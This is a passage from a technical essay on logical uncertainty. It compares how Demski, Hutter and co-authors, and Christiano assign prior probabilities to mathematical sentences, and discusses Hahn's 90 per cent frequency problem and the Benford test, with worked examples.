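Scott Garrabrant, who later helped develop logical induction, doubted that anyone had proposed a prior that makes simple sentences more likely to be true. Some proposals keep the probabilities of simple sentences closer to 1/2, which makes a simple sentence more probable when only one of several candidates can be true. But if exactly five of seven sentences are true, moving a simple one from 5/7 towards 1/2 makes it less probable. Steiner replied that one can always restate the problem in terms of competing possibilities,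 here the 21 ways to choose which five are true.

The second thought experiment is about whether stretches of π favour simple strings of digits. A program can print the m digits after position n if it contains n, m and a method for calculating π. For a hundred digits from somewhere in the first million, n and m need about 27 bits, whereas a typical string of a hundred digits needs about 332. Most strings are therefore too complex to appear so early. This does not imply that a hundred zeros are especially likely. The commenter lackofcheese suggested that the strings in π may look entirely random except that they occur early in π, and for many of them the shortest description may be the one that calculates π.

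If a program for a hundred zeros takes 40 bits, an exponential simplicity prior on the strings themselves would make that string about 10^88 times as likely as a typical string of the same length. The independence assumption makes the two strings equally likely. cousin_it pointed out that there are computable numbers in which every string of a given length provably occurs equally often in the long run. Steiner answered that simple strings could still be more common early in such a number.

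To test this, lackofcheese proposed comparing where strings such as 0000000000 and 0123456789 first appear in π with where random strings do. In 1997 Yasumasa Kanada found the first 0123456789 at position 17,387,594,880, somewhat later than the roughly ten billion expected for a random ten-digit string. One string is little evidence, but I would still bet on independence, because the short definition of π describes the whole sequence of digits without making any particular stretch look simple.

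In the last thought experiment, someone tries to write an expression equal to a number you know, and tells you only the expression's complexity. Steiner reasoned that a very simple expression cannot equal a number that takes more information to describe. As the expression gets more complex, it could have more wrong values and she has more chances to make a mistake, so he expected the probability of success to eventually fall.

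cousin_it doubted that it would fall to zero if the expression were random. Suppose the number is 42. A fixed share of long expressions will have the form "(something short that equals 42) + 0 × (anything)", and all of these equal 42. Steiner first objected that such an expression is only as complex as its short part. lackofcheese replied that he was confusing the complexity of an expression with the complexity of its value, and Steiner agreed. The theorem by Daxner and colleagues confirms the same effect for logical formulas, where every function keeps a positive probability however long the formulas become. But the person in Steiner's example is trying to write something that equals 42, so how often random expressions succeed is a poor guide to how often she will.

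## Priors over sentences and theories

A sentence such as "every number has Q" is a rule, because it implies every instance. A reasoner who wants to generalise from cases can therefore put her starting weights on sentences of logic instead of programs. Sentences are also logically related to one another, so evidence for one can bear on many others.

*Logical Prior Probability* (Demski, 2012) explains why the quickest way to assign prior probabilities to sentences fails. This method is to number all the sentences, write 1 for each true one and 0 for each false one, and apply Solomonoff's universal prior to the resulting string of bits. The universal prior doesn't take into account that the bits stand for sentences, so a reasoner who has accepted A would still give some probability to not-A. It is also designed for bits that arrive in order, but the consequences of a theory turn up in no fixed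 order, since no procedure can decide in general which sentences follow from it.

### Building a theory by random draws

Demski builds the logic into the prior by generating whole theories at random:

1. A random grammar produces a sentence, choosing each part with a fixed probability, so long sentences are rare.
2. If the sentence contradicts those already in the theory, the process discards it. Otherwise it joins the theory.
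3. The process returns to step 1 and never stops.

The probability of a sentence S is the probability that S ends up in the theory. The process never stops, but it settles each sentence after finitely many draws, because it eventually draws both S and not-S, and once one is in the theory, the other cannot enter.

The resulting probabilities are coherent. A theorem has probability 1 because it never contradicts a consistent theory, so it joins the theory whenever the grammar produces it. If A is in the theory and A implies B, no sentence that contradicts B can join, so B eventually joins too. B is therefore at least as probable as A.

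A pool of four sentences is small enough to work through by hand. Let U be "every number has Q", and let the grammar produce U, not-U, Q(1) and not-Q(1) equally often:

| First sentence drawn | Chance | What can follow |
|---|---|---|
| U | 1/4 | Q(1) |
| not-U | 1/4 | Q(1) or not-Q(1), equally often |
| Q(1) | 1/4 | U or not-U, equally often |
| not-Q(1) | 1/4 | not-U |

The theory contains U with probability 1/4 + 1/8 = 3/8 and Q(1) with probability 5/8. Any theory that contains U also contains Q(1), so conditioning on Q(1) raises the probability of U to (3/8) / (5/8) = 3/5. After Steiner's robot proved that U implies Q(1), it gave U a probability of 1/3, and confirming Q(1) raised that only to 1/2.

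The gain depends on whether the reasoner conditions on the confirmed case or adds it as an axiom. Conditioning on Q(1) favours U because theories containing U were certain to contain Q(1). If she instead writes Q(1) into the theory before the draws begin, every theory starts with it and this advantage disappears. Only the order of U and not-U then matters, so U has probability 1/2. Confirmed cases of a mathematical claim are theorems, but a reasoner who adds them to the axioms for that reason gives up most of what she could have learned from them.

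### Ten cases and twenty

Suppose the grammar produces U with probability 2^(−10). Then one random theory in 1,024 has U as its first sentence, so the probability of U is at least 2^(−10), however many instances of Q the language can express. Under Steiner's method, the probability of U was 1/(1 + 2^k) with k open instances, which approaches 0 as the reasoner considers more instances. Demski's process makes learning possible because it can add U in a single draw.

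A simplified model shows how fast the learning goes. Let U be true with probability exactly 2^(−10), and otherwise let each instance be the result of a fair coin toss. After n confirmed cases,

P(U) = 2^(−10) / (2^(−10) + (1 − 2^(−10)) × 2^(−n))

| Confirmed cases | P(U) | P(next case has Q) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.5005 |
| 5 | 0.030 | 0.515 |
| 10 | 0.500 | 0.750 |
| 15 | 0.970 | 0.985 |
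| 20 | 0.999 | 0.9995 |

Each confirmed case doubles the odds of U, so a sentence with weight 2^(−b) needs about b cases to reach even odds. A weight of 2^(−10) is high for Demski's grammar. He numbers the symbols of the language, and in his example each digit has probability 1/11, as does the decision to stop adding digits. A one-digit number therefore has probability 1/121. The sentence "for all v₁, p₁(v₁)" contains three one-digit numbers, which alone multiply its probability by 1/121³, or about 2^(−21), so it would need at least 21 confirmed cases.

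After a thousand cases, the simplified model puts the probability that 1,001 lacks Q well below 1 in 10^298. That is too confident, and it happens because the model leaves out general sentences other than U. "Every number except 1,001 has Q" predicts the first thousand cases just as well as U does. If its weight is 2^(−20), it still has a probability of 1/1,025 after those cases, which is a more sensible estimate of the chance that 1,001 lacks Q.

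The model also leaves out the sentence "some number lacks Q", which no finite list of confirmed instances contradicts. A random theory can even contain this sentence together with Q(1), Q(2) and every other instance, since the counterexample could be a nonstandard number. Demski accepts that, under his prior, the probability of a universal sentence therefore doesn't go to 1 as confirmed instances accumulate.

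The most serious omission is that the coin tosses describe only a reasoner who cannot yet work out the instances. Once the theory contains the axioms of Peano arithmetic (PA), the reasoner is logically omniscient again and learns nothing from checking cases. The model therefore fits an approximation to Demski's prior, not the prior itself.

Demski relies on the approximation for this purpose. If the proof of a sentence is too long for a program to find in the time available, the program handles the sentence exactly as it would an unprovable one, and assigns it a probability based on how well it fits the evidence. The probability of "every number has Q" will then tend to rise with each confirmed instance, even if a proof exists. He adds that making this precise requires further assumptions about how the approximation works.

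### A measure built from chosen models

*Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic*, by Hutter, Lloyd, Ng and Uther, begins by listing what a prior should do. The prior should agree with what the reasoner already knows, reduce to ordinary deduction when all probabilities are 0 or 1, and allow evidence to confirm universal sentences. The paper states these requirements as mathematical conditions and proves that some prior meets all of them. It uses higher-order logic, which can express general claims about properties and functions as well as about numbers.

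One of the conditions is named after the nineteenth-century mathematician Antoine Augustin Cournot, who held that an event of probability zero will not happen. No evidence can raise a probability of zero, so a reasoner who is to learn needs a prior that gives a positive probability to every sentence that might be true. Hutter and his co-authors require this of every sentence that holds in at least one *separating* model. In a separating model, if two functions that the language can define differ at all, they differ at some object that the language can name. This excludes models of arithmetic in which the only number without Q is a nonstandard one that no expression names.

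Their construction takes four steps:

1. List all the sentences that have a separating model.
2. For each sentence on the list, choose one separating model in which it is true.
3. Give the model chosen for sentence number i a mass of 1/(i(i + 1)). These masses are 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on, and they add up to 1.
4. The probability of any sentence is the total mass of the chosen models in which it is true.

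If U is the thirty-first sentence on the list, its probability is at least 1/(31 × 32) = 1/992, or roughly 2^(−10). This minimum again doesn't depend on the number of instances. The construction also satisfies the Gaifman condition, which rules out the unreachable counterexamples that Demski's prior allows.

The theorem puts few constraints on which prior to use. The list can be in any order, and step 2 allows any suitable model. The model chosen for the first sentence gets half the total probability, so every sentence true in it has a probability of at least 1/2. To take account of what the reasoner knows, the authors recommend moving from the prior to the closest assignment that fits the new constraints, as measured by relative entropy. These constraints can be probabilities, such as 1/2 for heads, as well as established facts.

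They also describe a more general construction. It lists all sentences as φ₁, φ₂, and so on, and divides a probability of 1 between φ₁ and not-φ₁. It then divides each share between φ₂ and not-φ₂, and continues down the list, giving nothing to a branch that contradicts itself. Every coherent assignment arises in this way for some choice of shares. Demski's process resembles a walk down such a tree, where both the order of the sentences and the branch taken are random.

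### The assignment closest to a starting function

Paul Christiano was a student at Berkeley and a research associate of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) when he proposed his method. According to the abstract in MIRI's *New report* (2014), the algorithm is tractable, and the main difficulty lies in relaxing logical consistency far enough for a reasoner with limited resources without losing the ability to make useful inferences. Steiner's *Top-Down and Bottom-Up Logical Probabilities* gives a stripped-down version in four steps:

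1. Choose a finite set of sentences, along with their negations.
2. Impose a weakened consistency condition that a computer can check quickly for pairs of sentences. For example, a sentence and its double negation must have the same probability.
3. Give each sentence S a starting weight w(S), which is larger for shorter sentences.
4. Among all the probability assignments that satisfy the condition, pick the one that is closest to the starting weights, as measured by cross-entropy.

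In its usual form, with weights that add up to 1, the cross-entropy is

−(w(S₁) log P(S₁) + w(S₂) log P(S₂) + ...)

A low probability for a heavily weighted sentence makes this sum large, so minimising the sum keeps the probabilities of such sentences from getting close to zero. If the consistency condition allows a sentence S to have probability 1, then S gets a probability of at least w(S).

To see this, let R be a permitted assignment with R(S) = 1, and move P a small fraction of the way towards R. The result is also permitted, as long as averages of permitted assignments are. P already minimizes the cross-entropy, so the move can't reduce it, which means that the sum of w(T) × R(T)/P(T) over all sentences T is at most 1. No term is negative, so the term for S, which is w(S)/P(S), is also at most 1, and P(S) is at least w(S).

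"Every number has Q" therefore keeps its starting weight no matter how many instances the reasoner adds to the pool, provided she includes that weight when she scales the total to 1. All three proposals give U a minimum of this kind. Steiner probably had something like this minimum in mind when he called the starting weights essential for guarantees about inductive learning. But to condition on ten confirmed cases, the reasoner also needs a probability that all ten hold together, so the pool must include their conjunctions too.

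### What a short sentence gains

Garrabrant had denied that the three proposals treat short sentences as more likely to be true, though all of this could suggest that they do. In his reply to Manfred, he said that the weights in his own proposal express how much he cares about being right on simple sentences. He read Christiano's method as giving higher priority to staying neutral on simple sentences. In Demski's, he said, the truth values of simple sentences are more likely to affect those of complicated sentences than the other way round. Steiner answered that Christiano's method minimises a cross-entropy, which pushes the probabilities towards being proportional to the starting weights.

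Garrabrant's and Steiner's descriptions of Christiano's method can both be right, depending on how much weight negations carry. If A and not-A each have weight w, their terms in the cross-entropy add up to −w(log P(A) + log(1 − P(A))), which is smallest when P(A) = 1/2. A larger w gives a stronger pull towards 1/2, as Garrabrant said. If negations carry no weight, three sentences of which exactly one is true get probabilities proportional to their weights, as Steiner said.

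The earlier sum that must equal A, B or C, with answers of 10, 20 and 30 bits and weights that halve with each bit, shows how much this matters:

| Method | P(A) | P(B) | P(C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum entropy | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Demski or Christiano, negations without weight | 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.000001 |
| Demski, negations weighted equally | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Christiano, negations weighted equally | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.01 |

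In the third row, the process almost always starts by drawing either the simplest sentence, A, or its negation, with equal probability. If it draws not-A, only B and C are left. Drawing B then has the same effect as drawing not-C, so B and C are equally probable despite their different lengths.

Suppose instead that exactly two of the three sentences are true. This is the same problem with each sentence replaced by its negation. If each sentence has the same weight as its negation, Demski's process therefore gives B and C a probability of 3/4 each and gives A, the shortest sentence, only 1/2.

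Giving A and not-A equal weight is a modification of the original prior. According to Garrabrant, Demski takes the modified version more seriously. In the original, producing not-A takes one more symbol than producing A. If the grammar chose evenly among its seven forms of sentence, it would produce A seven times as often as not-A. When nothing else bears on A, its probability would then be 7/8 merely because it was phrased without a "not".

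In the construction by Hutter and his co-authors, a sentence's length matters only if the list puts shorter sentences first. A short sentence then has a higher minimum probability, but so does its negation if the negation comes soon after it on the list.

### What a computer can do with each

| Proposal | What the exact version requires | What a computer can do |
|---|---|---|
| Hutter and co-authors | Knowing which sentences have separating models, and what is true in the chosen ones | Nothing that converges to a prior meeting their conditions |
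| Demski | Knowing whether each new sentence contradicts the theory | Converge on the right probabilities, with no known deadline |
| Christiano | A finite pool and quick checks on pairs | Run the method as defined |

Hutter and his co-authors point out that their tree construction is not an algorithm, because no procedure can decide which branches contradict themselves. In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) call a prior of this kind quite desirable, but cite a result by Will Sawin and Demski that it has no computable approximation. This means that even a program allowed to revise its answers forever would not settle on the right ones.

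Demski's prior is easier to handle because a program can approximate it by running the random draws many times. The exact version, as *Further Progress on a Bayesian Version of Logical Uncertainty* notes, needs a halting oracle, an imaginary device that reports whether any given program will ever stop. To estimate P(A) for a sentence A, the program continues each run until A or not-A joins the theory. After adding each sentence, it spends a time t looking for a contradiction and removes the sentence if it finds one. The estimate is the fraction of runs that end with A. The program increases t after every run, so later runs miss fewer contradictions and consistent runs eventually dominate the count.

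Conditioning makes this inefficient, because the program has to discard every run in which the first twenty instances don't all have Q. In the model with a weight of 2^(−10), only about 980 of a million runs remain. With a weight of 2^(−21), only one or two would remain.

Convergence is also a weak guarantee. Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues (2016), in *Inductive Coherence*, observe that a program could give a theorem arbitrary probabilities until it found the proof, switch to 1, and still converge to a coherent assignment. Its probabilities for a claim about a long calculation might be useless until it had done the calculation. They modified Demski's process to draw random programs that print lists of sentences, and proved a stronger property for that version. The modified process can also give PA as a whole a positive probability, although PA has infinitely many axioms.

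An earlier draft of *Logical Induction* criticizes Demski and Christiano, as it does Hacking, for rules that leave probabilities undetermined until a proof is found. This is a little unfair to Demski and Christiano, because their starting weights give probabilities before then. But those probabilities depend on a sentence's length and the relations the program has found, and neither author shows that they are good estimates for hard calculations.

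### Do the two ways of designing a prior converge?

Steiner calls designs like that of Hutter and his co-authors top-down, because they begin with properties that the finished prior should have. A bottom-up design, such as Steiner's own robot, begins with an agent that has particular information and limited time, and determines what that agent should believe. He noticed that the two approaches look much more alike once both have to run on a real computer.

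Steiner compares the simplified version of Christiano's method, his own maximum-entropy method, and a version of Demski's process with a finite pool of sentences and short consistency checks. Each method chooses some sentences, proves some of the simple relations between them, and assigns probabilities consistent with those relations. The starting weights are explicit in Christiano's method and equal in the maximum-entropy method. In Demski's process, they are the chances of drawing each sentence. If the pool contains only three sentences and exactly one is true, the first one drawn is accepted as true. Steiner concluded that some methods of assigning logical probability seem to converge.

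He acknowledged that he had picked Christiano's report as evidence for this because he had already noticed how similar it was to his own proposal. A reader summarised the point as starting with a distribution and modifying it through repeated consistency checks. The reply was that a method could just as well produce all its probabilities at once.

The resemblance is real, but it doesn't extend to the answers. With equally weighted negations, Demski's process gives C a probability of 25 per cent and Christiano's method gives it 1 per cent, from the same weights and the same logical relations. The gap is much wider for universal sentences. Take a pool with U, a thousand instances of Q and all their negations, 2,002 sentences in total, and let Demski's process draw each of them equally often, regardless of length:

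- U comes first in one run out of 2,002, and all the instances then have Q.
- In a run where U never enters, an even draw has settled each instance. The probability that such a run occurs and twenty particular instances all have Q is therefore at most 2^(−20).

After twenty confirmed cases, the odds in favour of U are at least 2^20 to 2,002, or about 524 to 1. Steiner's robot, given the same sentences and proved relations, still has 980 open instances and gives U a probability of 1/(1 + 2^980). Both methods start with equal weights, but the robot assigns them to labellings and Demski's process to the sentences it can draw. For a finite pool, whether the reasoner can learn from cases depends only on that choice, so she doesn't need to favour short sentences.

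She does need to favour some sentences when several general claims fit the evidence. Suppose she adds "every number except 1,001 has Q" to the pool, along with its negation and the instance for 1,001, and keeps all the weights equal. After a thousand confirmed cases, U and the new sentence are equally probable, and the probability that 1,001 has Q is 1/2 again. Weights that favour shorter sentences would make U more probable, because the exception takes more symbols to write.

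Steiner's reservation is about this step. A top-down designer can penalize length without saying where the penalty comes from, since the prior only has to have the required properties, but a bottom-up designer has to name the information that makes longer sentences less likely. Steiner could not find any. The argument that weights over infinitely many rules must be unequal doesn't apply to his agent, because its pool of rules is finite.

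Weighting sentences by length can make probabilities depend on notation, as the digit question shows. Formal arithmetic often writes a number as 0 preceded by one S for each unit, so 3 is SSS0. Suppose the reasoner has proved that the trillionth prime ends in 1, 3, 7 or 9, weights only these four sentences, and halves the weight for each extra symbol. The weights are then in the ratio 1 : 1/4 : 1/64 : 1/256, so she gives an ending of 1 a probability of about 79 per cent and an ending of 7 about 1.2 per cent. If she writes the endings as ordinary digits instead, the four sentences have equal length and each gets a probability of 1/4.

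## From a known frequency to a single case

Weighting sentences by length also causes trouble when a reasoner knows what fraction of a large collection of claims is true and has to assign a probability to one of them. Paul Christiano raised this problem at a MIRI workshop in December 2013. Suppose there are 10^100 claims, Q(1), Q(2) and so on, with no logical connection between them, and the reasoner learns that exactly 90 per cent of them are true. What probability should she give to a particular one?

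Most people would answer 0.9. In *Scientific Induction in Probabilistic Mathematics* (2013), a short report on the workshop's discussion, the mathematician Jeremy Hahn argues that Demski's process of building a theory by random draws instead gives about 0.5 whenever the claim has a short name. MIRI lists the report in *7 new technical reports and a new paper* (2013).

### Four requirements for a prior

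Hahn imagines a mathematician who can hold only finitely many sentences of a formal language in her memory. Her probabilities must respect the logical relations she can prove using those sentences alone. She can therefore be certain of the axioms of Peano arithmetic (PA) and their simple consequences but still be unsure of a theorem whose proof needs sentences outside her memory.

The workshop settled, very roughly, on four things to ask of her prior besides coherence in this limited sense:

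- A computer can calculate the prior, and can quickly approximate the result of conditioning on a new axiom.
- As her memory grows to take in the whole language, her probabilities approach a coherent limit that does not depend on the order in which she added the sentences.
- A sentence of length ℓ has a probability of at least 2^(−ℓ), unless logic forces its probability to be 0.
- If she conditions on "90 per cent of the claims in this sequence are true", each particular claim gets a probability of about 0.9, unless logic demands otherwise.

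According to Hahn, Demski's process behaves well as the memory grows and keeps the probability of every possible sentence above its minimum. It looks hard to run quickly and even harder to update quickly. Most of the workshop's discussion was about the requirement on frequencies, and Christiano was the first to notice that Demski's process seems to violate it.

### Why a short name lowers the probability

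A version with ten claims, exactly nine of them true, is small enough to calculate. Demski's process draws short sentences more often than long ones and keeps each one that does not contradict those it has already kept. If a claim and its negation are equally likely to be drawn, the process in effect tosses a fair coin for each claim it reaches. Once one claim comes out false, the rest must be true.

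| Order in which the process reaches the claim | P(claim is true) |
|---|---|
| First | 1/2 |
| Second | 3/4 |
| Third | 7/8 |
| Fifth | 31/32 |
| Tenth | 511/512 |

The ten probabilities average 0.9, as they should, but nearly all the doubt falls on the claims that the process reaches early.

With 10^100 claims, the process tosses fair coins for about the first 2 × 10^99. By then it has made 10^99 claims false, the most that the 90 per cent statement allows, so the remaining 8 × 10^99 must be true. The process tends to reach short claims first, so Q(1) has a probability of about 0.5. If the order were unrelated to the claims' names, each claim would have a probability of 0.9.

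Some very large numbers have short names too. For example, Hahn multiplies 7^(7^(7^7)) by π, rounds down, and keeps only the last hundred digits. The result, c, presumably looks like any other hundred-digit number, but unlike most of them, it has a description much shorter than its digits. The process again gives Q(c) about 0.5, while claims without short names get slightly more than 0.9 to make up the difference. If a claim's truth is unrelated to the length of its name, a bookmaker could buy wagers on the short-named claims for 50 cents each and collect 90 cents on average.

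### Conditioning, or adding an axiom

A reader objected that Hahn's note conditions on the 90 per cent statement by adding it to the theory as an axiom before the draws begin, when it should discard the runs in which the statement turns out false.

The reader illustrated the difference with three unrelated claims a, b and c, of which exactly one is true. Without that information, the process settles each claim by a fair coin flip, so each of the eight ways to label them true or false has a probability of 1/8. Three of these labellings contain exactly one true claim, and discarding the other five leaves each claim with a probability of 1/3. If the process instead takes "exactly one is true" as an axiom from the start and settles a first, a has a probability of 1/2, and b and c have 1/4 each. By the same symmetry, correct conditioning would give each of the 10^100 claims a probability of 0.9.

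Hahn admitted that he had written the note in a rush and that it might contain a mistake. He then repaired the example by adding a sentence to the pool: q, which states that exactly one of a, b and c is true. Suppose the process settles a first, then q, then b and finally c, tossing a fair coin whenever logic leaves both answers open:

| a | q | b and c | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | Both false | 1/4 |
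| False | True | Only b true | 1/8 |
| False | True | Only c true | 1/8 |
| True or false | False | Any values that make q false | 1/2 |

Conditioning on q discards the last row and doubles the probabilities of the others. This gives a probability of 1/2 for a and 1/4 each for b and c, even though the conditioning is correct and q is symmetric in the three claims. The reader assumed that the process draws only a, b and c. Once it can also draw q, the labellings are no longer equally likely. The asymmetry disappears if the process settles at least two of the three claims before it reaches q, because whatever is left then follows logically.

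In Christiano's problem, nearly all the runs that survive conditioning drew the 90 per cent statement early, or drew another sentence that implies it. Fair coins alone would make exactly 90 per cent of 10^100 claims true with a probability of roughly 2^(−5 × 10^99). If the statement takes 100 bits to write, the process is far more likely to draw it first, which happens in about one run in 2^100. In the runs that drew the statement itself, a claim with a short name still has a probability of about 1/2, and Hahn's conclusion holds for those runs, although his first argument did not establish it.

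### Rules that imply the frequency

Demski based his defence on the other runs. The rule "Q holds for exactly the numbers not divisible by 10" also makes Q true for exactly 90 per cent of the first 10^100 numbers. He considered this rule much more probable than a theory that settles 10^99 simple cases at random, so that most of the remaining cases must then be true.

He has a point, since the divisibility rule is short and a statement that counts up to 10^99 exceptions is awkward to write in formal logic. But we have to count the random theories together, and their total weight is about the same as that of the 90 per cent statement they all start from. Suppose that statement and the divisibility rule have equal weight. A reasoner who believes the rule but has not worked out the last digit of c gives Q(c) a probability of 0.9, and the random theories give it 0.5, so the average is 0.7. If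 the rule has 99 times as much weight, the weighted average is 0.896, and the problem almost disappears.

Hahn replied with a case that no such rule fits. Suppose the reasoner has observed a very large number of claims, 90 per cent of them true, and can find no pattern in the false ones. These observations refute the divisibility rule and others like it. She should expect about 90 per cent of the next 10^100 claims to be true. Hahn asked whether Demski's process would give each of these claims a probability of 0.9, or would give those with simple descriptions a probability closer to 0.5.

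Demski answered that a theory can imply a frequency without fixing any single case. For example, it might include "Q(n) is true exactly when F(n) or G(n) is", where nothing is known about F and G. If fair coins determine F(n) and G(n), Q(n) is true three quarters of the time, and longer combinations come closer to 0.9. He thought such theories would eventually have a high probability, but he accepted that the process might still give simple claims probabilities nearer to 0.5.

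A small calculation shows one way this could happen. If Q(n), F(n) and G(n) are equally easy to draw, the process reaches Q(n) before the other two in one run out of three, and then decides whether it is true by flipping a fair coin. In the other runs, Q(n) is true with probability 3/4. The overall probability is 2/3, so the process loses part of the intended frequency.

The difference between conditioning and adding axioms also matters in later work on the version of Demski's process that draws random programs, each of which prints a list of sentences. *A problem with the modified Demski prior* argued that this version cannot learn the frequency of a biased coin. *Modified Demski prior problem revision* limits the argument to a reasoner who adds each result as an axiom. Programs that guess every result then often contradict the axioms, even if they guess with the right frequency, while programs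 that rarely guess seldom do.

Suppose the coin gives "true" 90 per cent of the time. A program that guesses with this frequency matches a typical sequence of 100 results with a probability of about 2^(−47), while a program that prints nothing about the coin never contradicts the results. Programs of the second kind therefore come to dominate, but they do not help predict the next toss. Conditioning removes their advantage, because something else must then determine the 100 results. If fair coins do so, they match with a probability of only 2^(−100), which puts the programs that guess with the right frequency ahead by a factor of about 2^53.

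### When a simple name is evidence

Steiner defended priors over rules for a different reason. His robot would never reason from a frequency alone. It would discard every rule for Q that does not make Q true of exactly 90 per cent of the numbers, then rescale the weights of the rest. Since the remaining rules have different exceptions, the robot's probabilities would be around 0.9 but would vary from number to number.

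He thought these differences were proper. If the robot knows that Q fails for only one number, and that this number has a description of less than 100 bits, it ought to be more suspicious of numbers with short descriptions, because a number without one cannot be the exception. Steiner added that the effect nearly vanishes if Q holds for half the numbers. Reversing every label in a rule with this frequency gives another such rule of nearly the same length, so each number gets a probability of about 1/2, whatever its description.

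This is a good defence when the reasoner knows that all the claims are cases of one short definition. Christiano's claims are unrelated by stipulation, so the short name of c gives her no information about whether Q(c) is true. Hahn worried that a simplicity prior would treat c differently from a number with no short description, even though both look equally random. He asked Steiner to consider a sequence that is true at random 90 per cent of the time. He wanted to know whether the robot, after seeing the first million values, would give similar probabilities to a later claim with a simple name and one with a complicated name. Steiner replied that his robot knows something about the complexity of Q, and that a poor method of updating caused the behaviour in the note.

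He suggested choosing whole labellings at random and throwing away any that break the 90 per cent statement. A workshop participant replied that this works for a finite set of sentences, but the answers depend heavily on which sentences the set contains and do not approach a limit as the set grows. The evidence would also have to be a statement about 90 per cent of the claims in the reasoner's own memory, which he found awkward and did not know how to make work.

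### One claim in two collections

Hahn distinguished two skills that a reasoner needs, generalising from cases to a rule or a frequency, and specialising from a rule or a frequency to a single case. He thought that most proposals, including Demski's, could generalise. It is easy to specialise from "Q holds for every odd number" to 994,543, but much harder from "Q holds for 90 per cent of the numbers up to ten million", particularly if the claim about 994,543 also belongs to another sequence with a different frequency.

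For example, two collections of 1,000 claims might have 100 claims in common, with 900 true claims in the first collection and 400 in the second. These totals do not determine how many of the shared claims are true. It could be none or all 100, because the rest of each collection's true claims can be among its other 900 members.

The most even distribution over the labellings that fit both totals gives a shared claim a probability of about 84 per cent. This is closer to 90 than to 40 because the method starts from 1/2 for every claim, and 90 per cent is further from 1/2 than 40 per cent is. A reasoner with no reason to start from 1/2 would have none to accept 84 per cent. If one collection lay entirely inside the other, she could use the frequency in the smaller one, but here neither collection contains the other.

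### Repairs proposed at the workshop

Hahn lists three ideas and says that none of them is yet a complete proposal.

Christiano suggested choosing the coherent assignment that maximises a weighted entropy, with more weight on shorter sentences. (The formula in the note lacks the minus sign that would make it an entropy.) This may be easier to compute, but the simple version does not solve the 90 per cent problem, because it again gives claims with short names lower probabilities. Suppose the only sentences that carry weight are ten unrelated claims, nine of them true, and their negations. At the maximum, the logarithm of each claim's odds is inversely proportional to its weight, so claims with more weight stay closer to 1/2. If one claim has four times the weight of each of the others, it gets a probability of about 65 per cent, and the others get about 93 per cent.

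Hahn thought the most promising approach was to change the evidence. The reasoner would condition on the statement that a claim chosen at random, with shorter claims more likely to be chosen, is true with a probability of 90 per cent. The short claims could not then all have a probability of 0.5, because they carry much of the weight and the weighted average must be 0.9. The language has no way to express its own weights, but Hahn thought that new symbols and an extended definition of coherence could provide one. Even then, this weighted statement would differ from the plain count that the reasoner learns in Christiano's problem.

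The remaining idea is to use compression. A sequence of claims that are true 90 per cent of the time carries only about 0.47 bits per claim, so a million of them fit in about 470,000 bits. If the process used such an encoding to draw sentences in groups instead of one at a time, it might produce the right frequency automatically. Hahn found this less promising than changing the evidence.

In the discussion, someone proposed drawing evenly from a finite pool, regardless of length. This would restore 0.9 if all the claims were in the pool. Demski objected that a reasoner who did this would no longer prefer simpler theories, and so could not use the method for induction in general.

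### A test with a numerical answer

"About 0.9, unless logic demands otherwise" is too vague to prove anything about. Garrabrant, Bhaskar and colleagues (2015), in *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and The Benford Test*, replaced it with an exact requirement. Their example uses numbers that grow extremely fast:

- 3↑3 is 3^3, or 27.
- 3↑↑3 is 3^27, or 7,625,597,484,987.
- 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents containing more than seven trillion 3s.

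Each further arrow repeats the operation before it, and 3↑ⁿ3 stands for the number with n arrows. The test sentences are "the first digit of 3↑ⁿ3 is a 1", for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on. The first two sentences are false, and nobody will probably ever find out whether the third is true.

All these numbers are powers of 3, and the first digits of powers of 3 provably follow Benford's law. The law gives the first digit d a frequency of log₁₀(1 + 1/d), which is about 0.301 for d = 1. Six of the first twenty powers of 3 start with a 1. So someone who has to guess quickly about 3↑↑↑3 should give a probability of 0.301 that it starts with a 1. Steiner's robot would say 1/9 if it had proved only that the number has exactly one first digit and that this digit is not 0.

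A method passes the Benford test if it answers each sentence within a set time limit and its answers approach log₁₀(2) as n grows. The method gives each sentence only one answer, so the answers converge over the sequence of sentences. Demski's approximation instead converges on a single sentence, revising its probability as it gets more time.

A programmer could pass the test by writing 0.301 into the code, so Garrabrant and colleagues wanted a method that passes for every similar sequence.

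### Irreducible patterns

The right probability for a single case depends on more than the overall frequency. When a property alternated from one number to the next, Laplace's rule gave a probability of 1/2 that 1,001 had it, although the pattern was obvious. The overall frequency is the best answer only if no quick test picks out cases with a different frequency.

The 2015 paper makes this precise for an infinite set S of sentences, each of which the axioms of set theory either prove or refute. Some program must be able to recognise the members of S within a time limit T. Now let any other program W, k bits long, select members of S within the same limit, and let r be the fraction of true sentences among the first m that it selects. S is an irreducible pattern with probability p if there is a constant c such that, for every W and every m of at least 3 for which W selects that many,

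|r − p| < c × k × √(log log m) / √m

With c = 1 and a 10-bit program, this permits a gap of about 0.15 after 10,000 selections and 0.016 after a million. Longer programs are allowed a larger gap because there are so many of them that some will select an unusually high or low share of true sentences by chance. The rate at which the gap shrinks comes from a theorem about coin tossing, the law of the iterated logarithm. If independent coin tosses decided which sentences are true, S would satisfy the definition with probability 1, and a bound that shrank any faster would exclude some truly random sequences.

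A method passes the generalised Benford test if its answers approach p along every irreducible pattern. This rules out the behaviour Christiano noticed. A method that kept giving 0.5 to the short-named members of a 90 per cent pattern would fail if there were infinitely many such members, however rare.

The definition also prevents the kind of conflict between frequencies that Hahn described. Suppose two irreducible patterns share infinitely many sentences. The program that recognises one pattern selects the shared sentences from the other, so the frequency among the shared sentences must approach each pattern's probability, and the two probabilities must be equal. If two collections share infinitely many sentences but give conflicting frequencies for them, at least one collection is not an irreducible pattern.

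In *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and the Benford Test*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) assume that the sentences about 3↑ⁿ3 form an irreducible pattern with probability log₁₀(2), which nobody has proved. They note that little depends on this example, since any sufficiently fast-growing sequence that follows Benford's law would serve.

### Searching for a reference class

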